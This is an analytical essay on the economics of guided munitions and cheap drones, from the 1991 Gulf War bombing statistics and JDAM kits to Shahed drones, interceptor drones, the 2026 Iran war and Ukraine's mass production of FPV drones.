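Most bombs American forces dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were unguided, though some television viewers who watched guided bombs fly into buildings took these to be typical. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, American forces used 210,004 unguided bombs and 9,342 guided ones. Guided weapons of every kind, including missiles, made up 7.6 percent of the total number and 84 percent of the cost. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided bomb about $30,000.

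The auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed, and they rejected the slogan "one target, one bomb". They also found no consistent link between the use of guided weapons and success. In seven of eleven target classes, aircraft had dropped more guided munitions on the targets that survived than on those destroyed.

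Their best evidence concerned 13 bridges that Navy aircraft attacked.

| | Laser-guided bombs | Unguided bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped | 34 | 85 |
| Spans dropped | 3 | 1 |
| Bombs per span | 11.3 | 85 |
| Cost of bombs per span | $420,000 | $120,052 |

On these figures, guided bombs cost three and a half times as much per span as unguided ones, the opposite of the result at Thanh Hoa, but this counts only the bombs. If an aircraft carried two guided bombs or six unguided ones, each span took about six sorties with guided bombs and fourteen without. The eight or nine sorties saved would cover the extra cost of the guided bombs if each sortie cost more than about $35,000, including its share of tankers, jammers and losses, which is plausible for a carrier jet in 1991. The unguided figure is also based on a single span, so one more or one fewer would have changed it greatly.

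The finding about surviving targets is weaker than it looks, because planners send more bombs to targets that are hard to destroy. Crews usually hit a target with several kinds of weapon before anyone assessed the damage, so the auditors could seldom tell which had worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* called the agency's advice almost the worst imaginable, though the magazine's publisher, the Air Force Association, exists to promote the Air Force. Watts, who led the official survey's work on the effects of the bombing, reports that guided weapons did most of the damage that analysts could identify in the target files.

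The auditors' own interviews support Watts on small targets. Most crews bombed from medium or high altitude to avoid guns and short-range missiles, and pilots called it "ridiculous" to expect an unguided bomb to hit a tank from there. Watts calculates that a bombing computer accurate to 25 feet from a height of 3,500 feet would miss by 127 feet from 18,000. The GAO evaluation was right about the slogan and about unguided bombs being cheaper against troops spread over a wide area. It had a weak case when it advised the Pentagon to reconsider its planned mix of guided and unguided weapons, and the services went on to buy guided ones in far greater numbers.

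### A kit for less than $40,000

Laser guidance fails in cloud, smoke and dust. In May 1991 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Merrill McPeak, asked for a precision weapon that would work in any weather. The result was the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, a tail kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The kit steers the bomb to a set of coordinates using motion sensors and GPS. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McPeak refused to pay more than $40,000 a kit, although estimates from earlier programmes were about $68,000.

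The price was well below his limit. Through 2005 the Pentagon had bought 105,286 kits at an average of $21,379, and Defense Industry Daily's *USA Orders 10,000 JDAMs for $240M* gives a price of $24,000 each for an order in 2006. A complete 2,000-pound weapon, with its bomb and fuze, cost about $33,000. The managers had set the price limit first, made companies compete under it and let them use commercial parts. The Department of Defense's *JDAM December 2018 SAR* (2018), a regular report to Congress, states that the programme had no history of cost growth. It had reached its original goal of 87,496 kits in 2004, and the factory could by then make 45,000 a year.

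Crews first used the kit in combat over Serbia in 1999, and the share of guided weapons in American air campaigns rose quickly.

| Campaign | Guided share of American air weapons |
|---|---|
| Southeast Asia, 1962–73 | Laser-guided bombs: at most a third of 1 percent, by weight |
| Iraq, 1991 | 7.6 percent |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 30 percent |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | nearly 60 percent |
| Iraq, 2003 | about two-thirds |

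### Thirty years from proof to adoption

The second cost argument was broadly right about efficiency. In 1973 researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, called laser-guided bombs "spectacularly good". Yet guided weapons did not become the majority until about thirty years after the 1968 trial, so a forecast of rapid adoption based on the cost per target would have been wrong.

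Part of the delay came from the cost of equipment other than the bomb. An aircraft needed a pod to aim the laser, and in 1972 Vogt, by then commanding the Air Force's side of the campaign, had six pods. The commander in 1991 had over a hundred aircraft able to find targets and guide bombs to them. By 1999 a targeting pod cost $3.2 million. Spread over a hundred bombs, that adds $32,000 per bomb, more than the bomb costs.

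Commanders' most common objection was the weather. Vogt, who later commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said that for nine months of the year it was either dark there or the weather was extremely bad. During the last big bombing campaign over North Vietnam, in December 1972, his crews could use lasers in only one eight-hour period in eleven days.

Air forces also had their own reasons to prefer aircraft to munitions. Fighter pilots owed their standing to skill at dive bombing, which guided bombs made less valuable. Generals wanted to spend on new aircraft first. The F-16 had a computer that dropped plain bombs very accurately on practice ranges, and many officers concluded that a smart aircraft with cheap bombs would do nearly as well as guided bombs. But they had practised at heights that turned out to be too dangerous over Iraq.

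It is hard to say how much each cause mattered. The JDAM needed neither clear air nor a laser pod, its price was acceptable to the services, and use rose sharply within five years, which suggests that the practical objections were serious. But companies had been working on tail kits with motion sensors since the early 1980s, and unit price cannot explain why the Air Force and Navy tested them successfully late in that decade and then dropped them until the Gulf War.

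Watts offers a more general rule that armed forces adopt guided weapons early when the target can manoeuvre freely and no unguided weapon will do, as when one submerged submarine hunts another. The US Navy was turning to guided torpedoes for that purpose before the Second World War ended. Tank crews had a gun that worked, so they kept it. The rule fits submarines and tanks, but bridges do not move, so Watts relies instead on the culture of the Air Force to explain the case of guided bombs.

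Guidance did not always succeed, either. The US Army's Copperhead, a laser-guided artillery shell for use against tanks, cost about $33,000 in 1983, over 50 percent more than when production began four years earlier. A forward team had to coordinate its timing with a gun battery miles away and keep a laser on the target for the last 13 seconds of the shell's flight. The Army fired about 90 Copperheads in the Gulf War.

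An accurate bomb will still miss if it is given the wrong coordinates, so a buyer of guided bombs also needs satellites, aircraft and analysts to find targets and check the damage. Watts thinks this is why other countries found the American system harder to copy than Germany's armoured divisions of 1939. It also fits Horowitz's distinction between the price of a weapon and how much a military must reorganise to use it. Over Syria from 2015, Russia relied mainly on plain bombs and an aircraft computer that calculated when to drop them, the same approach the US Air Force had taken with the F-16. Russia began using large numbers of cheap guidance kits only in 2023, when Ukrainian air defences had made it too dangerous to fly over the target. By 2024 it was dropping tens of thousands of guided bombs a year.

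### Jamming and stocks since 2022

A satellite signal is very weak by the time it reaches the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown it out. Early in 2023 Ukraine received JDAMs fitted with wings for longer range, and within months American officials were discussing bombs that had missed because of Russian jamming. A JDAM that loses the signal can still steer by its motion sensors, but its typical miss grows from about 5 metres to as much as 30. At 30 metres, the chance of landing within 3 metres of a bridge support would fall from about one in five to about one in 150.

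The Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell that costs about $100,000, fared worse. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that its success rate in Ukraine had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent after six weeks. At the same price per shell, that raises the cost per hit from about $140,000 to $1.7 million. Jamming does not affect laser guidance, and manufacturers have added better antennas and, for the JDAM, a seeker that homes on the jammer. A cost per target from one year of a war may therefore be badly wrong the next year.

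Limited stocks have been a separate problem. In the first two months of the war, the United States promised Ukraine about 7,000 Javelins, portable anti-tank missiles that steer themselves after launch. Mark Cancian of CSIS estimated this was about a third of the American stock. Factories were making about 2,100 a year, so replacing the promised missiles would take more than three years. In war games that CSIS reported in 2023, the United States ran out of its long-range anti-ship missiles within a week of fighting over Taiwan.

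Purchases have also varied widely. The Pentagon bought about 14,000 precision munitions in 2015 and 69,000 in 2018, after the campaign against Islamic State had depleted its stocks, but it requested only 17,000 for 2022. The average price rose from $73,000 in 2018 to about $207,000 in the 2022 request. The Congressional Research Service's *Precision-Guided Munitions* (2020) names cost as the main disadvantage of these weapons, especially long-range missiles. A standard JDAM glides only about 15 miles, so it is cheap per target only if the aircraft can get that close. Against an enemy with strong air defences, hitting the same target may require a missile that costs a million dollars or more.

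## Loitering munitions and Shahed-type drones

An air force that faces strong defences can fire expensive missiles from a distance or send something cheap enough to lose. Israel Aircraft Industries began work on a cheap weapon of this kind in the 1980s. Its Harpy, an early loitering munition, took off from a canister on a truck, flew up to about 500 kilometres and circled until its sensor detected an air defence radar. It then dived into the radar with a 32-kilogram warhead. If the crew switched the radar off, the Harpy could keep circling until they switched it on again, which a fast anti-radar missile could not do.

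### Thirty years of small orders

The Harpy sold steadily in small numbers. China bought some in 1994 for about $55 million, and South Korea, Turkey and India followed. The successor, the Harop, had a camera and an operator, so it could also attack targets that were not transmitting. American infantry in Afghanistan used the Switchblade from 2012. It weighs about 2.5 kilograms, comes in a tube and carries roughly a grenade's worth of explosive. Russia showed the Lancet in 2019 and from 2022 used it in large numbers against Ukrainian artillery, usually after another drone had found the gun.

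| Weapon | In use from | Approximate price | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | about 1990 | $500,000 | about 100 in South Korea's order |
| Harop | 2000s | up to $10 million, including ground equipment | 10 in India's 2009 order |
| Switchblade 300 | 2012 | $6,000 to over $50,000 | over 700 to Ukraine |
| Lancet | 2019 | $35,000 | hundreds a month |

The two prices for the Switchblade come from an NBC News report in 2022 and from US Army budget papers, and they probably cover different things. Ukraine's air defences shot down 809 Lancets in one month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

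One reason for the thirty-year wait is that the early weapons were expensive. A Harpy cost half a million dollars, about as much as a good missile, and could attack only one kind of target. Low demand was another reason. In the 1990s the US Air Force began developing LOCAAS, a small jet-powered loitering munition with a target price of about $33,000 in large quantities, close to the reported cost of a Lancet today. The Air Force never bought it. American aircraft could fly almost anywhere they liked in those years, so there was little need for a weapon that kept them out of danger.

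### Nagorno-Karabakh

Loitering munitions became famous in the autumn of 2020, when Azerbaijan took 44 days to recover much of the land in and around Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. It used Harops and other Israeli loitering munitions alongside the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that drops small guided bombs and returns to base, and published videos of the strikes almost daily. Oryx, a group that counts destroyed and captured equipment, found about 185 Armenian tanks and far fewer Azerbaijani ones. President Aliyev said drones alone had destroyed a billion dollars' worth of Armenian equipment. Many commentators concluded that a middling state could now buy an effective air force for the price of a few jets, and some again declared the tank obsolete.

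In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and two co-authors disputed the claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states against strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. They argued that air warfare is still a contest between aircraft trying to hide and defenders trying to find them. A slow drone is easy to shoot down once a radar has found it, so it survives only where the defender's radars are old, jammed or badly coordinated.

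Many of Armenia's air defences in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war were Soviet systems from the 1970s and 1980s, designed for larger and faster aircraft. Azerbaijan flew old, unmanned biplanes over the front to make the air defence crews reveal their positions. It also spent over three times as much on defence as Armenia, so the war offers little evidence about whether weak states can beat strong ones. Armenia gave in only after Azerbaijani infantry climbed to the hilltop town of Shusha and took it on foot.

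The war in Ukraine soon confirmed this argument for large drones. TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, then mostly disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences. The argument is weaker for drones that are worth using even if nine in ten are lost, because they have much less need to hide. Russia began using one such drone, the Shahed, in September 2022.

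### What a Shahed costs

The Shahed-136 is an Iranian one-way attack drone, about 3.5 metres long, with a piston engine. It flies at 150 to 180 kilometres an hour, usually to coordinates entered before launch, and has a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Russia first imported it and then built its own version, the Geran-2, at a factory in Tatarstan.

Most estimates of a Shahed-type drone's price fall between $20,000 and $50,000. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists several. An Israeli missile expert suggested $20,000 to $30,000 early in 2023, Forbes Ukraine used $50,000, and a British analyst who had examined the parts of a captured drone estimated about $80,000. CSIS used $35,000, which it considered a cautiously high figure because Russia had since simplified the drone. For example, an engine that Ukrainians recovered in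 October 2024 had no starter or flywheel.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some add up the retail prices of parts found in a wreck, while others estimate a factory's cost per drone after it has built thousands. The selling price can be much higher than either. According to documents that hackers released in 2024, Iran agreed to charge Russia about $193,000 a drone on an order of 6,000. The design also keeps changing. Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN in 2025 that Russia's cost per drone had fallen from $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000, which is still twice the CSIS figure. By then, many of the drones had larger warheads and antennas that were more resistant to jamming.

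### What Russia got for the money

The CSIS study used the Ukrainian air force's daily reports from 28 September 2022 to 28 December 2024. Over that period Russia launched more than 19,000 missiles and drones, including over 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 percent of the drones failed to reach their targets because the defenders shot them down, jammed them or sent them off course. The ground-launched Iskander-M missile got through 89.9 percent of the time.

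If a Shahed costs $35,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of arriving, it costs $350,000 per target struck. The cheapest missile on this measure, the Kh-22, cost about $1 million. Most of the disagreement over the Shahed's price doesn't change this ranking, since even at $80,000 a drone it would cost $800,000 per target struck. But at the $193,000 Iran charged, it would have cost nearly $2 million, about twice as much as the Kh-22, so the drone became a bargain for Russia only when Russia could make it at home.

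The air force reports show which drones got past the defences but not what they destroyed, so "struck" overstates the evidence. A Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds of explosive and a Shahed about 110. The drone cost about seven times as much as the missile per pound of explosive delivered, so it is better suited to targets such as transformers and apartment blocks than to bridges or bunkers.

The air force data also make the drone look worse than it was, because they include Russia's foam and plywood decoys along with the real drones. If a third of the launches had been $5,000 decoys, and none of the decoys had got through, the cost per target struck would have been about $250,000.

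From September to December 2024, Russia launched an average of over 1,800 one-way attack drones a month, more in those four months than in the previous 23 combined. This increase came two years after the first strikes, and Russia spent most of that time building the factory.

### Does the defender go bankrupt?

A Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million. Firing one at a $35,000 drone gives a cost-exchange ratio (the defender's spending divided by the attacker's) of about 85. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, and many others have used this figure to argue that the drone will exhaust any country that defends itself this way.

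Journalists made the same case about the Red Sea, where the Houthis in Yemen began firing drones and missiles at merchant ships in late 2023 and American destroyers shot many of them down. Headlines often compared a $2 million naval missile with a $2,000 drone, a ratio of 1,000. That drone price is almost certainly too low for something that flies hundreds of kilometres out to sea. In *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence* (2024), Aaron Shiffer, an American naval officer at a NATO research centre, puts Houthi weapons at $30,000 to $1 million each and the ratio at between 2 and 100. He also puts the cost of the munitions that American and British forces used to stop 24 drones and missiles on 9 January 2024 at $17 million.

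Critics of the ratio say it uses the wrong denominator. An army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute argues that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. The officer imagines a tenth of the 200 ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel in October 2024 reaching cities, which would have meant twenty 750-kilogram warheads. In The Washington Times (2026), Robert Greenway, a former adviser to President Trump, makes the same case with a smaller attack, in which a single drone got through to Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, in January 2024 and killed three soldiers.

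Wes Rumbaugh, writing for CSIS, adds that a captain often has no cheap option. A destroyer's missiles are chosen before it leaves port, for the worst threat it might meet, and its short-range weapons cannot protect merchant ships miles away. In early 2024 the *Gravely* used a cheap weapon, its rapid-fire gun, to stop a cruise missile, but only after the missile had come within a mile of the $2 billion ship.

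The critics are right that a $4 million interceptor can be a sensible purchase, but some of them overstate its benefit. Shiffer compares the $17 million spent on 9 January with a tanker and cargo worth $120 million, a ratio of about seven (the article says 9.4). This assumes that the interceptors saved a whole ship, but the drones might have missed anyway. Shiffer also compares the $17 million with the $10 billion a day that a closed Suez Canal would cost the world. But by the article's own figures, over 55 percent of shipping had already diverted around Africa, so the interceptors did not keep the route open in the sense this comparison requires.

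A defender needs both comparisons because they help with different decisions. Suppose a drone has an even chance of wrecking a $20 million transformer. A $4 million interceptor that always works prevents $10 million in damage on average, so it is worth firing. A $4,000 interceptor that works 60 percent of the time prevents $6 million in damage on average, so it is worth trying first, with the expensive one held in reserve. Even the Modern War Institute's officer concedes that using Patriots on $500 drones is unsustainable, and wants more cheap weapons as a lower layer of defense.

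Neither comparison covers what happens when the interceptors run out, a risk apparent in the April 2024 defence of Israel. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, which draws on interviews with Americans who took part, the US Air Force put eight F-15Es with eight missiles each and four F-16s with six each across the drones' expected routes. The jets had 88 missiles for over 200 targets and fired them all within 20 minutes. The drones were so slow that pilots could let some pass, hand others to fresh aircraft, and then turn back and catch up. They would not have had time to do this against faster drones.

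### The 2026 Iran war

American and Israeli strikes that began on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran answered by attacking the Gulf states. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* covers the first eight days of March, when drones made up about 71 percent of the weapons that Gulf governments reported. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles. Iran accepted very high losses to use up interceptors and disrupt ports, refineries and airports.

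Reuters (2026) reported that by 3 March the Emirates had intercepted 755 of 812 Iranian drones, and 57 had fallen inside the country. If each drone cost $50,000, the figure American officials tend to use, Iran was paying about $700,000 for each one that got through, twice what CSIS had estimated for Russia. The defenders paid much more. If they had used one $1 million air-to-air missile for each interception, they would have spent about nineteen times as much as Iran.

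Cheap drones were probably not the main reason the stock of Patriots shrank during the war, contrary to the popular account. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concludes that American forces almost never fired Patriots at cheap drones, though Gulf states may have done so in the first days. American forces shot drones down from helicopters and fighters, with guns and with air-to-air missiles that cost up to $1 million. Patriots were fired mainly at ballistic missiles, against which they have no cheap substitute. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) counts at least 1,700 Patriots that the coalition fired in five weeks. Air defence crews commonly fire two at each incoming missile, so 850 ballistic missiles would account for all 1,700. The Emirates alone had engaged 433 by the end of March, according to Janes.

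The United States could afford the Patriot missiles it used. Small Wars Journal puts the price of the current Patriot missile at $3.9 million and reports that the United States used 1,060 to 1,430 of its prewar stock of 2,330 in the first 39 days. Those missiles cost $4.1 to $5.6 billion, well under one percent of a year's American defence spending. Replacing them is harder because Lockheed Martin makes about 600 a year and roughly half go to allies. At 300 a year, the United States would need about four years to replace them, and CSIS's estimate is not much lower.

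This shortage affected decisions in a way that the exchange ratio never had. Fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire broke down, and Korte (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes that by the end of the month the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriots left, about a third of its prewar stock. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump shelved plans to escalate partly because of the low stocks. Israel apparently let some cluster munitions fall without trying to intercept them, according to a think-tank report described by Fox News. The Army has since signed a seven-year, $58 billion contract for more Patriots, but missiles bought in 2026 will not arrive until 2029 or later.

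The defender's costs also depend on the attacker's stocks. Iran fired over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but after a week its drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and its missile launches by 90 percent. Much of the drop was probably due to American and Israeli aircraft hunting launchers and stores, though Iran may also have held weapons back for a longer war. An estimate of the defender's costs based on the first four days would have been several times too high.

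Cheap drones have also helped major powers, which the cost argument did not suggest. The usual fear was that they would help poor states and armed groups against rich ones. Iran and the Houthis did gain from them, but so did Russia, and in 2026 the United States used LUCAS, its own copy of the Shahed, in the war against Iran. LUCAS costs $35,000, flies about 500 miles and carries a 40-pound warhead, but it came too late for the United States to have many of them. CSIS also reports debris in the Emirates from what may have been a Russian-built Geran-2, so Russia, which bought the design from Iran, may now be supplying Iran with drones.

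### Interceptor drones

Ukraine could not have afforded to shoot down Shaheds with Patriot missiles, and its allies could not have supplied enough of them. In late 2024, American factories were making 48 Patriot missiles a month, while Russia was launching over 1,800 drones a month. Ukraine relied instead on truck-mounted machine guns, jamming, a network of microphones that picked up the sound of the engines, and, from 2025, interceptor drones. Most of these interceptors are small electric aircraft that a pilot steers into the Shahed or blows up next to it.

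Interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, according to C4ISRNET, and President Zelensky has put their average success rate at over 60 percent. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025. In February 2026 they brought down over 70 percent of the Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed around Kyiv, according to General Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, and about one in three of all aerial targets across the country.

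At $4,000 per interceptor drone and a 60 percent success rate, each interception costs about $6,700, and the exchange ratio against a $35,000 Shahed falls from 85 to about 0.2. Syrskyi's own figures for the month imply a lower success rate, with about 6,300 interceptor sorties destroying just over 1,500 Russian drones of all types, or 24 percent. Some interceptors that found no target may have landed and been reused, but if every sortie had used up an interceptor, each kill would have cost about $17,000 and the ratio would be about 0.5. The ratio would be higher against decoys, which made up about a third of Russia's large attacks.

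Units had been receiving over 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, but in February they flew about 225 sorties a day. Some of the drones must have gone into stock, and Syrskyi may not have counted every unit, but the difference suggests that the interceptors themselves were no longer scarce. The commander of drone operations at Lazar's Group, one of the most effective interceptor units, told Military Times that the real need was better radar. The $3,000 to $5,000 cost of an interceptor doesn't include radar or crews.

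Even so, the cheap interceptor is the clearest case in this war of a defender reversing an unfavourable cost ratio. Between 11 and 17 May 2026 Russia launched 2,500 drones, and Ukraine shot them down at a high rate. *A war of drones*, by the data journalists Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), reports that Russian launches then fell noticeably. An analyst who extrapolated from the Patriot's cost ratio in 2024 would have missed the reversal, because cheap interceptors were only beginning to appear then.

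### Russia's jet drones

Russia responded with faster drones. In early 2025 it had tried a small Chinese jet engine on the Geran, which roughly doubled the drone's speed to 300 to 350 kilometres an hour, and newer models reach up to 650. Ukraine's microphones were set up to recognise the sound of a piston engine, and its electric interceptors could not catch a jet. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026, about 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September, when Ukraine stopped only 55 percent of them.

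Estimates put the cost of Russia's new jet-powered drones at several times that of the Geran-2, so they lose much of the older drone's cost advantage, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026).

| Drone | Assumed unit cost | Share getting through | Cost per drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed and Geran-2, 2022–24 | $35,000 | 10% | $350,000 |
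| Geran-2, December 2026 | $35,000 | at most 5% | $700,000 or more |
| Jet drones, September 2026 | $140,000 | 45% | $310,000 |
| Jet drones, December 2026 | $140,000 | 20% | $700,000 |

The 2026 figures for the share of drones stopped come from Ukrainian officials, who have reason to make their defences look good. Mykhailo Drapatyi, now commander-in-chief, said on 6 December that Ukraine was stopping at least 80 percent of jet drones and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary ones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). On these assumptions, the jet drone was over twice as cost-effective as the Geran-2 in September, but the difference had disappeared by December.

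Ukraine's recovery has been expensive. F-16 fighters make 40 percent of the jet-drone kills, and Drapatyi said the F-16s were short of air-to-air missiles. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) gives a range of $2,000 to $4 million for stopping one jet drone, depending on the weapon. The old exchange ratio has therefore returned for many interceptions, and this time the missiles Ukraine needs are also in demand in the Gulf.

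Ukraine's interception rate has improved, but about as many drones still get through because Russia is launching many more. According to Vivdych's (2026) *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 255 jet Shaheds got through in one week of late November, compared with about 70 other drones. At that rate, about 1,100 jets would get through in a month, close to the 1,200 or so that did in September. The United Nations counted 95 percent more civilian deaths in Ukraine in October 2026 than a year earlier, though drones were only part of the cause. Ukraine stopped just 8 percent of Russia's ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, and only a few systems, such as the Patriot, can intercept them.

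Zelensky says Russian documents show plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If all of that went on jet drones at $140,000 each, it would buy about 85,000, or 7,000 a month. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told The New Voice of Ukraine that Ukraine can design interceptors fast enough to catch them and that the difficulty is making the interceptors cheaply in large numbers.

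## FPV drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian volunteers could assemble FPV (first-person-view) drones on a kitchen table, whereas Russia needed a factory in Tatarstan to make the Shahed cheaply. An FPV drone usually has four rotors and measures seven to twelve inches across. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers it into the target, where it explodes. These drones cost about $400 each and fit the predictions of cost arguments about as well as any weapon has. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, several people had predicted something like them, and others had argued against those predictions.

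### Forecasts before the war

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer at the National Defense University in Washington, made the fullest case in *The Future of Warfare* (2014). He argued that robotics, artificial intelligence and 3D printing were shifting the advantage from a few complex weapons to many simple ones. Researchers in England had printed a drone for about nine dollars, and farmers were already photographing their vines with quadcopters that flew themselves. He reasoned that software able to point a camera could also point an explosive. He predicted that within the decade American forces "should expect to be attacked by these weapons on every combat deployment". He thought armed groups and less scrupulous states would use them first, since they would worry less about hitting the wrong target.

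Two years later, in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, Hammes (2016) calculated that a small factory with 100 3D printers could make 10,000 drones a day, or about 3.6 million a year. He did not forecast how many drones anyone would use. He expected the most dangerous ones to find targets by themselves, which would make jamming useless, but thought that remotely piloted drones would come first because hobbyists were already flying them with goggles. He also wrote that cheap drones would outrange artillery "without artillery's large logistics and training tail". In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses*, a longer version for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Hammes (2016) wrote that aircraft carriers took almost 20 years to overtake battleships, so navies had been right to keep buying battleships at first.

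In the National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), a committee advising the US Army expected enemies to be able to fly coordinated groups of tens to hundreds of small drones by 2025. The committee thought it practically impossible to predict such drones more than eight years ahead.

Two sceptics, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, concentrated on larger systems in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* but also discussed small drones in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). They thought only the richest and most advanced countries would field drones good enough to affect the balance of power. They expected armed groups to find mortars and car bombs more cost-effective, and thought rifle fire or off-the-shelf software could stop most of the drones then in use.

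Hammes was more accurate about who would use the drones and when. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and militias were attacking American bases in Iraq with drones by 2021. He was also right that pilots with goggles would come before autonomous swarms. But the users who bought small drones by the million were two state armies, and they relied far more on Chinese parts and manual assembly than on 3D printers. The sceptics were wrong about who could afford to fight with drones, since Ukraine is one of the poorest countries in Europe. Their remarks about jamming and mortars have proved more accurate. Neither side foresaw that a shortage of artillery shells would lead to mass adoption.

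### A substitute for shells

Robert Brovdi, a grain trader who volunteered in 2022, was in the trenches near Kherson that summer when he remembered a drone he had bought for his son. He had several brought to the front and used them to find Russian tanks for a nearby artillery brigade. His unit armed FPV drones at Bakhmut the next year, according to DroneXL, a drone news site retelling a profile from The Economist. A colleague knew someone who raced FPV drones. The team practised flying them into water-filled condoms hung from trees, then taped American grenades to the frames.

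Many Ukrainian units were experimenting with FPV drones because Russia was firing several times as many shells as they were. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), by officials at the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, dates the arrival of FPV drones to 2023 and attributes it to the shortage of artillery ammunition. Charities bought the first large batches. In December 2023, as American military aid stalled in Congress, President Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year. A $400 drone was much cheaper than a 155-millimetre shell, which by then cost Western buyers several thousand dollars. Availability probably mattered more than cost, because Ukraine could make drones itself and could not get enough shells at any price.

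*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, gives a similar explanation for the 2024 expansion. After its 2023 offensive failed, Ukraine was short of soldiers and could not rely on its allies' deliveries, so it concentrated on the one method that worked and was under its own control. This created a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones could systematically hunt Russian forces.

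The state organised demand and left manufacturing largely to private companies, which make about 90 percent of FPV drones. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes new drone companies inside brigades, new military specialities for operators, and a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Horowitz thought the need for this kind of reorganisation would hold back many buyers of a cheap weapon. Ukraine managed it within about two years, while fighting for survival.

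### How many drones Ukraine makes

Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts Ukraine's 2025 drone production at about 3 million, while Molloy puts it at 4.5 million. *The $500 Drone That Kills a $3M Tank* (Bojor and Mandache, 2025) gives 4.5 million as the number Ukraine planned to buy that year, so Molloy's figure may be a target that other writers later repeated as output.

| Period | Quantity | What the figure covers | Source |
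|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 | Drones made | Just Security, Molloy |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | Planned purchases | Bojor and Mandache |
| 2025 | about 3 million | Drones made | Just Security |
| 2025 | over 200,000 a month, or about 2.4 million | Drones used | Molloy |
| Early 2026 | over 8 million a year | Factory capacity | National Security and Defense Council |

If factories made about 3 million drones and frontline units used about 2.4 million, the other 600,000 or so would be in stock, lost in training or defective. Some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before flying them. Even by the lower production estimate, output grew at least 600-fold in three years. Molloy describes the increase from 5,000 to 4.5 million as 900 percent, but 4.5 million is 900 times 5,000.

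Production capacity is a poor predictor of how many drones reach the front. Making 8 million drones a year at $400 each would cost $3.2 billion, and factories can't plan for that volume without firm orders. Almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers also depend on Chinese components. The drones are cheap partly because of China's huge consumer electronics industry, which also sells to Russia.

### The share of damage

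Drones now cause most of the casualties on the front. In January 2026 Ukraine's security council attributed 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. Molloy and the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) both attribute about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to small drones of all kinds. Brovdi, who now commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, has claimed that drones cause more than 90 percent of Russian losses, though independent analysts give lower figures.

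Bojor and Mandache estimate that FPV drones accounted for 65 percent of Russian tank losses by early 2025. For the T-90M, one of Russia's best tanks, they put the share at about half, counting only cases in which an FPV drone made the final strike. A crew may already have abandoned a tank that hit a mine or lost a track, so the loss can't be attributed entirely to the last weapon that hit it.

These shares probably overstate the role of drones somewhat. A drone films its own attack, and Ukraine gives units points for hits they can prove on video, whereas a shell leaves no such record. A high share is also weak evidence of efficiency, since drones would cause most of the damage done by any army that had few shells. The 80 percent figure also includes reusable drones that drop bombs. In 2025 the points scheme ranked one of these, the Vampire, as the most effective strike system on the battlefield.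 It can carry 15 kilograms, and Molloy puts the price of a heavy drone of this type at $20,000. If it survived 50 flights, it would cost $400 a flight, the same as an FPV drone, and could drop several munitions each time.

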